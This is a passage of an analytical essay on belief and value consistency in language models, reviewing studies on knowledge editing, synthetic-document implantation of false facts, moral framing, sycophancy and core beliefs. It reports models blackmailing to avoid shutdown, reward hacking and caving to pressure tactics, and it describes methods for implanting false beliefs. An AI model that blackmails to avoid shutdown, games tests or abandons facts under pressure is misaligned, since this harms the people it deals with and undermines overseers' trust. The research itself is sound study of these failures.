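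The model still did poorly on reversals when no chain of other facts led to the answer. One question was about a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. To find the diver, the model went through the names it had learned one by one in its reasoning, recalling that the first was an architect, the next a hoverboard racer, and so on. This is like searching a phone book for the owner of a number. It can work for the 120 names in that dataset, but not for everyone a model has read about. It also fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers what the person did. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model did much better on reversals when the facts were in its context.

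The reversal curse is therefore good evidence that models don't automatically infer what follows from a new fact. But as with the bassist Bobby Paterson, failing to produce a name isn't evidence of a conflicting belief.

### Changing one fact and checking the others

Knowledge editing methods change some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, contradicting what it held before. For example, an edited model might say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) checked what else changed after such edits. They call the further changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.

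One of their example edits adds the claim that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows how often GPT-2 answered four kinds of question correctly after edits by three methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. Each percentage is an average over many edits.

| What should be true after the edit | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a logical rule | Prince is Nicholas's sibling | 39% | 27% | 29% |
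| Facts that combine the edit with facts about the new person | Prince has a sibling with Nicholas's profession | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| Facts that reach the edit through another description | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Nicholas | 14% | 38% | 39% |
| Facts that the edit shouldn't affect | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34% | 38% | 39% |

Two other tests checked whether the edit carried over to other names for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and whether the model still listed Prince's existing siblings. Edits nearly always carried over to other names. Across all six tests, the editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the kind of fact. These figures include only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit.

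Much of the inconsistency looks like damage from a crude intervention. If each edit had created a small fragment and left the old belief in place everywhere else, the model should usually have given its old answer when it failed a test. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME for each of three models, and the old answer accounted for only 21% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model either declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The edits also often spoiled unrelated facts, as the last row of the table shows.

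The models again did better with the new information in their context. Cohen and colleagues left Llama's weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On one set of invented changes, Llama averaged 83% this way, compared with 49% after editing with ROME. These models are old and small by today's standards, but Chaudhry and colleagues also found that context worked better in a much more capable one.

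### What should have followed?

It isn't always clear which answers a ripple test should count as correct. One of the rules Cohen and colleagues used is that siblings have the same mother. That is a reasonable guess about Prince and Nicholas, but they could be half-brothers with different mothers.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this difficulty is fundamental. A model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from a third country. Philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which of these is closest to what we already believe. The consequences of more extreme edits are even harder to work out. If the Moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese that the authorities called rock, but nobody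 can say what else would have to be different.

People rarely face the problem in this form because they usually learn things from someone, with some evidence. If a friend says that the Space Needle is in London, you can ask whether they mean a replica. An edit comes with no source and no reason to believe it, so a model that kept its other beliefs about Seattle might be reacting sensibly. Hase and colleagues also question whether training a model for a few steps on "Beyoncé's latest album is" gives it new evidence at all. Models learn from fixed collections of text, which don't directly teach them how to revise a belief when the world changes.

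They therefore built a small artificial world in which the right answer is known. They generated sentences from a database according to fixed probabilities, so that someone who had studied at a school of architecture was likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same sentences plus an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. So uncertainty about the right answers can't explain all the failures, though it makes their size hard to judge in ordinary models.

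### Training on thousands of false documents

People usually learn an important fact from many sources, such as news reports, textbooks and conversations, and learn its causes and effects along with it. Synthetic document finetuning imitates this by training a model on many artificial documents written as if a false claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

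One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. Another language model used it to plan, write and revise different types of document. The researchers then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without measures such as mixing in web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when it was irrelevant.

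They compared the method with a knowledge-editing method and with prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. Three tests measured generality, or whether the model used the fact without a direct question about it:

- It had to carry out a related task, such as writing software for a smart oven.
- It had to answer a question about a consequence of the fact, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
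- It had to make a rough estimate that depended on the fact indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

Prompting and training on documents both did well on these tests, while editing did badly. Prompting and document training differed when the researchers challenged the false claim. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude that it was true. When the researchers told a model without this training to pretend that the claim was true, it did so until they asked it to scrutinize its reasoning. This is some evidence that the models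 trained on documents weren't just pretending.

The results also depended on how plausible the claim was. To test whether a model stores implanted facts like ordinary knowledge, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts into a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to tell them from true ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe pick it out? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Never |
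| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | For 2 of 5 claims |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Usually |

On most measures, the probability that the model gave to the false version of a fact before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well that version later took hold. Blatantly false versions were the most fragile.

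The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law comes closest to the kind of conflict that Lewis described. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. In an access table, these would be two rows with contradictory information. A simpler explanation is that a request to find errors implies that the text contains some, so a model that was unsure about gravity might reasonably pick the least plausible sentence. To rule this out, the researchers could ask for errors in a text that states the inverse cube law alongside an obvious mistake, and see whether the model still calls the law false.

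### Integration by degrees

Slocum and colleagues' other experiments suggest why their method works better than training on a single sentence. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how much the documents differed from one another. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as the other models but did much worse on the indirect tests. Models trained on more varied documents did better on those tests. This fits Berglund and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained on 30 paraphrases of a fact could not use it in reverse. If people file a fact under the place where they learned it, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest, variety should help them in a similar way, because a fact learned in many settings would have many copies.

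The models learned about as much from documents with invented experts, or no experts, as from documents with real and reputable institutions. A careful believer would weigh how trustworthy the sources were, so the spread of a fact through a model's answers doesn't show that the model accepted it for good reasons.

How well a fact spreads depends on how it reached the model. A model can easily combine a fact in its context with other facts, but it also gives that fact up easily when challenged. If the model learned the fact from a few training sentences, it may recall it only in the order those sentences stated it. After training on thousands of varied documents, the model can use the fact in inferences about distantly related topics and maintain it when challenged, provided that the fact doesn't contradict too much of what the model learned before.

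Training can change these differences. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a statement of the fact, so that the model would treat any fact in that position as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. It still gave in to a user's objections more often than models trained on documents about the single fact in question. But those models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, so their training had spread to matters that the false fact had no bearing on.

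A belief can also pass most of these tests without replacing the one it contradicts. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to cheat like this often start to misbehave in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate cheating with being bad. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate.

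Next, they trained it on programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. It ended up misbehaving more than models that had never seen the documents. If the new view had replaced the old association, learning to cheat shouldn't have made the model worse in other ways. On a combined misbehavior score from 0 to 1, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. But adding an instruction to the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case kept the scores about as low as those of models that never learned to cheat.

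The documents could create a new association when the model had no old one to overcome. Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and models that later learned to cheat gave more weight to consequences when reasoning about ethical questions. They suspect that the first set of documents failed because it was tiny compared with the pretraining text that links cheating with bad behavior, and it may even have strengthened that link. They tested only one model and one kind of cheating, so a larger or better designed set might work.

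It is debatable whether this is evidence that the model didn't believe what it said. We expect beliefs to guide speech and action, and a network's response to further training is neither. But before that training began, all of the model's answers would have misled someone trying to find out whether the new view had replaced the old one.

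## Moral and political answers that change with framing and domain

Jose and Stastny's model praised reward hacking, but learning to cheat still made it misbehave in other ways. Whether cheating is acceptable is a moral question, and models often give conflicting answers to moral and political questions. These conflicts are harder to interpret than conflicts over facts.

Suppose Ana sees her best friend's husband on a dating app. Sensible people disagree about whether she should tell her friend, so researchers have no agreed answer to check a model against. A model's answers may vary between yes and no just because the case is close. Some philosophers also think moral judgments express attitudes such as approval, rather than beliefs. That dispute doesn't matter here, because an access table can record which judgment guides a model in each condition whether or not the judgment is a belief.

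A new framing can also change what is morally relevant. If one version of the story adds that the friend once said she would want to know, the model has a good reason to answer differently. Even a small change in wording can change the question, so someone who thinks either choice is fine can consistently answer no to both "Does Ana have to tell her friend?" and "Does Ana have to keep quiet?"

To hold the moral facts fixed, an experimenter should keep the story identical across versions of the question and offer two options that cover everything Ana could do, such as telling her friend and not telling her. The experimenter can then ask people to answer the versions and say whether they mean the same thing. If people's answers also shift, the wording may have changed the question's meaning. Each version needs a new conversation, since Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found in *Do LLMs have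 core beliefs?* that models can abandon even plain facts when a user keeps pushing.

Many experiments change more than the wording of a question. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about protecting or harming people with different protected attributes. The models' preferences among groups depended on the dilemma. This may not be a framing effect, because protecting someone and harming someone are different acts, which a person with settled values might treat differently.

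### Consistency across versions of a question

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. GPT-4 wrote the questions, paraphrased them and translated them among English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Two of the researchers checked the English paraphrases and found that only three of 657 on controversial topics changed the meaning. One of the three replaced the question of whether the government should offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship with whether doing so was the government's responsibility.

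Moore and colleagues compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. For the multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave each option. On their scale, 0 means the probabilities never changed, and about 0.46 means the answers to yes-or-no questions flipped completely. They also gave the controversial American questions to 165 people; 81 answered paraphrases and 84 answered related questions.

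The larger models were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and the people averaged 0.29, where a lower score means more consistent answers. Both the models and the people were much more consistent on some topics than on others. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Models were also fairly consistent across languages and formats, though most were somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended answers.

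The comparison with people probably favors the models. A person who leans 60–40 toward allowing euthanasia has to choose each time, so they may say yes to one version of the question and no to another. A model with the same leaning can give "yes" a probability of 60% every time and get a perfect score for consistency. This might also help explain why the version of Llama 3 without post-training looked more consistent on related questions, with an average of 0.12. If its probabilities stayed near the middle, they could not differ much from one question to the next.

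The high score on euthanasia isn't strong evidence of divided values either. Answers to related questions may differ because the questions are about different things. As Moore and colleagues point out, people can disapprove of euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

### Saying no and doing nothing

People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm that results from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Some moral theories also treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, so this tendency isn't necessarily inconsistent. But advice on whether to tell Ana's friend would be inconsistent if it changed depending on which option the question mentions.

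One question isn't enough to tell whether a model prefers inaction or just tends to say no. The table shows how each tendency would affect the answers of a model in Ana's position.

| Question | A model that always prefers inaction | A model that always says no |
|---|---|---|
| Would you tell her? | No, so it keeps quiet | No, so it keeps quiet |
| Would you keep quiet? | Yes, so it keeps quiet | No, so it tells her |

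Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models either to advise people on moral dilemmas or to predict what people would decide. The first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did. In further work, the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question to ask the opposite could reverse their advice. People's advice showed no such bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models kept both biases in more everyday dilemmas, in which the human participants showed neither.

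People's answers did not change with the rewording, which suggests that the moral question stayed the same. The models' reversals are therefore a fault in their advice, but they don't show that the models have two moral views.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tested the bias on newer models and concluded that it doesn't come from shifts in moral judgment. Huang describes the effect with the formula

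$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In Ana's case, we can read $P$ as the probability that the model chooses to tell the friend. The model's own leaning toward telling her is $\theta$, the push from the wording is $m$, and a smaller $s$ makes the model act more decisively on the total.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5, $m$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 1. When the question is "Would you tell her?", the pull toward "no" works against telling, and the model chooses telling 27% of the time. When the question is "Would you keep quiet?", the same pull favors telling, and the model chooses it 88% of the time. The two wordings get opposite advice most of the time, though the model's leaning is the same in both. If $\theta$ were 4, the model would choose telling 92% of the time with the first wording and over 99% with the second.

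This is the same kind of explanation Smolin and Wilder gave for their weaker models, which combined one belief with different cut-offs. If it is right, changing the wording should reverse answers in close cases but not in clear ones, which fits Moore and colleagues' finding that models are more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Fragmentation would be a better explanation if changing the wording also reversed answers in clear cases, and the new answers were consistent with the model's other answers under that wording. Huang concludes that researchers measuring a model's values have to combine its answers across different wordings and orders instead of asking once.

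### What happens when a model has to choose

Political questionnaires raise a further problem, because models often decline to take sides. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 propositions and has no neutral option. When ten models, now outdated, took the test without being told they had to choose, four never chose an option, and even the most compliant failed to choose one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63% argued both sides.

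Most earlier studies had told the models to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, including a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the number of usable answers varied widely. Researchers still use forced choice. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet moral dilemmas and, when a model declined to answer, prompted it again to pick one of the options. Such answers can also depend on trivial details. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgments were highly sensitive even to relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

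Röttger and colleagues then tested two of the models with ten near-identical wordings of the request for an opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording made it contradict itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. The temperature was zero, so random sampling wasn't the cause, but at that setting a shift in the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49% is enough to reverse the answer. Moore and colleagues' score would barely change with that shift, which may partly explain why they found models so much more consistent. They also mostly tested larger models.

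When Röttger and colleagues had the models write an opinion piece or a blog post instead of choosing an option, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 propositions, and Mistral with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. The researchers report that the open-ended answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social matters. However, this apparent change in ideology could arise if the models only became less willing to agree with anything. Its direction would then depend on which statements they had agreed with before, since a model that starts rejecting left-wing statements looks more right-wing even if it rejects right-wing statements too.

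Some evidence suggests that a model can have a stable general leaning and still give unreliable answers to particular propositions. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which negating the propositions made GPT-3.5 look much more centrist, though still on the libertarian left. In their own test, both models also stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings, even though the models' positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models' political leanings point the same way across different questionnaires.

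### Do models rank outcomes on one scale?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for unified values. The researchers compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They instructed the models to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to the other.

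They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that express how much the model values each outcome, that would reproduce these preferences. In their method, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $u_x$ and a variance $v_x$, which allows for inconsistent choices. The model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{u_x-u_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. This puts real limits on the choices. Suppose every pair has a combined variance of 1, and the model prefers a parrot to a goldfish 84% of the time and a goldfish to a snail 84% of the time. Each gap is then about 1, so the gap between parrot and snail is about 2, and the model should choose the parrot over the snail about 98% of the time.

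The larger the model, the better its choices fitted such a scale. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the parrot to the goldfish, the goldfish to the snail, and the snail to the parrot. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Larger models were also better at valuing a gamble by the utilities of its possible outcomes.

One criticism is that the forced choices create this coherence. A model that would normally say two outcomes can't be compared has to pick one, so the method may record a preference where there was none. Röttger and colleagues make a similar objection to political tests. But forcing a model to choose can't by itself make its choices consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of triples would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Something must guide the larger models' choices, even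 if it is only how pleasant each outcome sounds.

A more serious limitation is that averaging the two orders can hide a conflict between them. If a model preferred the parrot 90% of the time when it came first and 10% when it came second, the average would be 50%, and the method would treat the model as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models gave more consistent answers to variations of the same comparison. But nearly all the choices came from one short prompt, so the results mainly show that a model's preferences among outcomes are coherent when they are elicited in one way. A model could have different values under different conditions and still be just as coherent within each one.

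One of their tests used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and compared each reply with the utilities estimated from forced choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the same preferences have some influence outside the forced-choice format, though the models often chose something else.

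Some of the preferences conflict with principles that models usually endorse. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they note that it may deny any such preference when asked directly. They calculated the exchange rate by fitting a curve to the utility of $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Here $a$ measures how much the number of lives affects the model's choices, and $b$ is higher for countries that the model favors. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between the two values of $b$. With a gap of 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to 1 if $a$ is 1, but 10 to 1 if $a$ is 0.2. A slight preference for one country can therefore look like a very strong one if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. We can't tell from the ratio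 alone whether GPT-4o strongly favors Japanese lives or is bad at weighing quantities.

### From giving advice to taking action

A model may also advise people well about moral dilemmas and then behave badly when it faces one. Anthropic tested models in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents that could read and send emails on their own. Models from several companies sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

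In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in the safety training of Claude 4. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no access to tools such as email. They think that when Claude worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. That would fit fragmentation by domain, since what Claude learned from the training conversations would guide it in other conversations but not in agentic work.

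They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
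| A larger set of scenarios with ethical reasons | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | About zero |

The result for advice is surprising because the examples were so unlike the tests. In those examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet about 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

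The model trained on advice also misbehaved least overall on a broader automated assessment of its behavior, whereas training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehavior on separate measures. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on such scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from them.

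Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time, so the subject of the conversations can't alone explain the improvement. They conclude that it helps to teach a model why some actions are better than others. That is plausible, though the rewriting may have improved the examples in other ways too.

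Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better after such training also tended to behave better. This suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it, but more training on the documents could have improved recall and behavior separately.

These successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some of the many sets of examples they tried worked much better than others. But it means that a model's good behavior in one domain is a poor guide to its behavior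 in a domain researchers haven't tested.

### When stated principles and particular judgments conflict

A model that condemns blackmail in conversation but commits it as an agent could have two fragments, one that treats blackmail as wrong and one that treats it as an acceptable means to an end. Or it could have a single value and apply it badly, for example by giving too much weight to the goal in its instructions. The alternative explanations for conflicting factual answers, such as insincerity, also apply here.

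One transcript that Kutasov and colleagues print favors the second explanation. Before the extra training, a model instructed to serve American interests noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail". It went ahead anyway, reasoning that being shut down would prevent it from pursuing its goal. Unlike Egan's friend at the computer, who had failed to recall the power cut, this model had the moral objection in its context and overrode it. The transcript is only suggestive, though, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its decision.

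Another of their experiments favors fragmentation. The researchers took ordinary safety conversations and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Training on both the modified and ordinary conversations reduced misbehavior in the agentic tests somewhat faster than training on the ordinary ones alone. The tool descriptions shouldn't matter to a model that reliably applies a single objection to blackmail, but they could if the model had learned to treat conversations and agentic work as different elicitation conditions.

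After training on the constitution, models described their views differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think", and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude persona. If so, an answer about Claude's principles might not describe the values that guide the model's behavior.

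Researchers could decide between the two explanations by questioning the model in the middle of its agentic work. If the model has a second fragment, it should then defend blackmail and advise another AI in the same position to use it. If it says that blackmail is wrong but blackmails someone anyway, its value is probably the same in both settings but too weak to control its actions.

Sommer and Lombrozo showed people their own contradictory answers about whales. Researchers could likewise show GPT-4o its choices about lives next to its statement that all lives are equal. If the model then corrected its choices, and made fairer ones in new conversations that only reminded it of the principle, it most likely had one value that it had failed to apply. If it went back to trading ten lives for one despite the reminder, poor recall of the principle couldn't explain those choices.

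## Answers that change in the course of a conversation

A model can also contradict itself within a single conversation. Suppose it correctly tells a user that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the user objects, and the model then says that the capital is Sydney. The objection could have this effect in three ways:

- It could supply evidence. The user might paste in a news report that the government has moved to Sydney.
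- It could apply social pressure. The user might say they are hurt and expected a friend to trust them.
- It could change the role the model takes itself to be in. The user might be so insistent that the model treats the exchange as a game in which Sydney is the capital.

Of these, only evidence gives the model a good reason to change its answer about Australia. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sokol and colleagues cite research suggesting that models learn it because the people who rate their replies prefer agreeable ones.

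A bare "I don't think that's right" is hard to classify because it both puts pressure on the model and gives it weak evidence that its answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. By Bayes' theorem, an objection should divide the odds that the answer is right by four. A model that was 95% sure should still be 83% sure, so it should keep its answer. A model that was 60% sure should fall to 27%, and may well be right to switch. Further objections add no evidence if the user would keep objecting whether or not the model was right.

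### Correct answers about the climate

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well leading models answer questions about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models got 88% to 96% of textbook questions right. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and presenting made-up evidence. Every model backed down, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

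EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy across the 15 models fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when their answers were challenged. Roughly eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. If a third of the models' correct answers changed, about 26 in every 100 changed after a bare objection, another 7 changed after stronger challenges, and 67 stayed the same.

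Leona Verdadero, the lead author at UNESCO, attributes the changes to sycophancy, saying that AI aligns with users' preferences "instead of sticking up for the facts" (quoted in Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*). Most of the changes came before the user had offered any evidence beyond the disagreement itself, which supports this explanation. But the models may have been least sure of the answers they changed first, and giving those up can be reasonable. We can't tell without knowing how confident the models were before the challenge.

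The timing also doesn't show that fake evidence is less persuasive than simple disagreement, because the fake evidence came last and was used only on answers that the easier challenges hadn't changed. A fair comparison would start some conversations with the fake evidence.

### Repeating a false claim

The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026), a news release about a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven older models in long conversations that contained repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more likely to affirm them on obscure topics, as we would expect if models' beliefs are more stable on topics they know well.

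Some of the models accepted a false statement, then rejected it, then accepted it again, which the researchers call reverberation. This is hard to explain as a change of belief, since repeating a statement gives the model no new reason to switch. A model that was close to undecided could easily switch back and forth by chance, and so could one with competing tendencies to agree with the user and to correct them.

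Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their errors when given a second chance. This suggests that they still had access to the right answer in the same conversation. But offering a second chance hints that the first answer was wrong. On true-or-false questions, a model that reversed its answer whenever it was asked again would correct every error, but it would also make every correct answer wrong. The climate results show that this is a real concern.

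To rule it out, researchers have to challenge both right and wrong answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues test models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

The Arizona researchers also had trouble interpreting some replies. DeepSeek-R1 came out as the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably tell what it meant. Sarcastic agreement with a claim doesn't show a change of mind.

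### Do models have beliefs they won't give up?

People may treat some beliefs as fixed. Someone who can't refute the argument that life might be a dream still doesn't seriously doubt that they have hands. Sokol and colleagues call these core beliefs. Because so many other beliefs depend on them, we would expect a believer to keep them even when they can't answer the argument against them.

Researchers looking for core beliefs in language models tried to get 16 models to accept five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight of the models were available by October 2025, and the other eight were their successors in February 2026. The researchers used four kinds of challenge, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself.

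| Kind of challenge | What the user tells the model |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | It only repeats its training data, which it can't check, so it should treat every claim as uncertain |
| Relational | It should trust the user, as a friend or partner would, over the anonymous texts that trained it |
| Concession exploitation | It has admitted that it doesn't really know, so it should stop defending its answer |
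| Meta-argumentative | Its replies follow a predictable pattern of conceding a point and then dodging the consequences |

All eight of the older models gave up the claims they first defended under relational pressure alone, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, kept to the facts even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything. Typically, a model first conceded an abstract point, for example that its confidence merely reflects patterns in its training data. It then applied this to facts about the world, and finally dropped the claim. When a model still held out, the researchers criticized its style of arguing until it gave in.

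Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these facts as contested claims and defended them until they ran out of rebuttals. The obvious alternative to giving in was to admit that they couldn't answer the argument and keep the belief anyway, but no model did this.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because "giving up" a claim could mean either endorsing the false one or suspending judgment. A model that accepts that it can't verify anything may suspend judgment about the Earth's shape to be consistent. But being unable to verify anything is no reason to believe the Earth is flat, so a model that goes on to endorse that claim has made a much worse mistake. The researchers don't report how often each happened.

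The researchers also counted a model as having failed if it gave way in just one of five conversations. This is a fair way to show that a belief can give way, but it doesn't measure how fragile the belief is. The number of turns isn't a good measure of that either, because the researchers adapted their challenges to the model's replies. Nobody has put people through the same conversations, so we don't know how many would give in just to end them.

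Some of the models' replies read more like acting than a change of mind. One user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data "like a shield". It replied that it was putting the shield down, and it asserted that the Earth is flat. The script also included an instruction to reject the true claim with no caveats and "State it plainly as our shared ground." A model that obeys this instruction may have changed only what it says.

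### Why some beliefs move more than others

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes that a belief's resistance to challenge depends partly on the model's other beliefs. For example, a model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo would be more fragile if the model also found it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

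To measure this for a believed statement $P$, they take every other statement $x$ in the same dataset that the model doesn't reject, and calculate how often $P$ would remain believed given $x$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability among the model's beliefs. If $P$ stays above $t$ with 176 of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.88.

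The probabilities come from probes that classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. For $\Pr(P\mid x)$, a probe reads the model's activations for a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$."

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. The probability of a statement on its own predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models.

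They then tested whether the less stable beliefs moved more under pressure. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." They measured movement as

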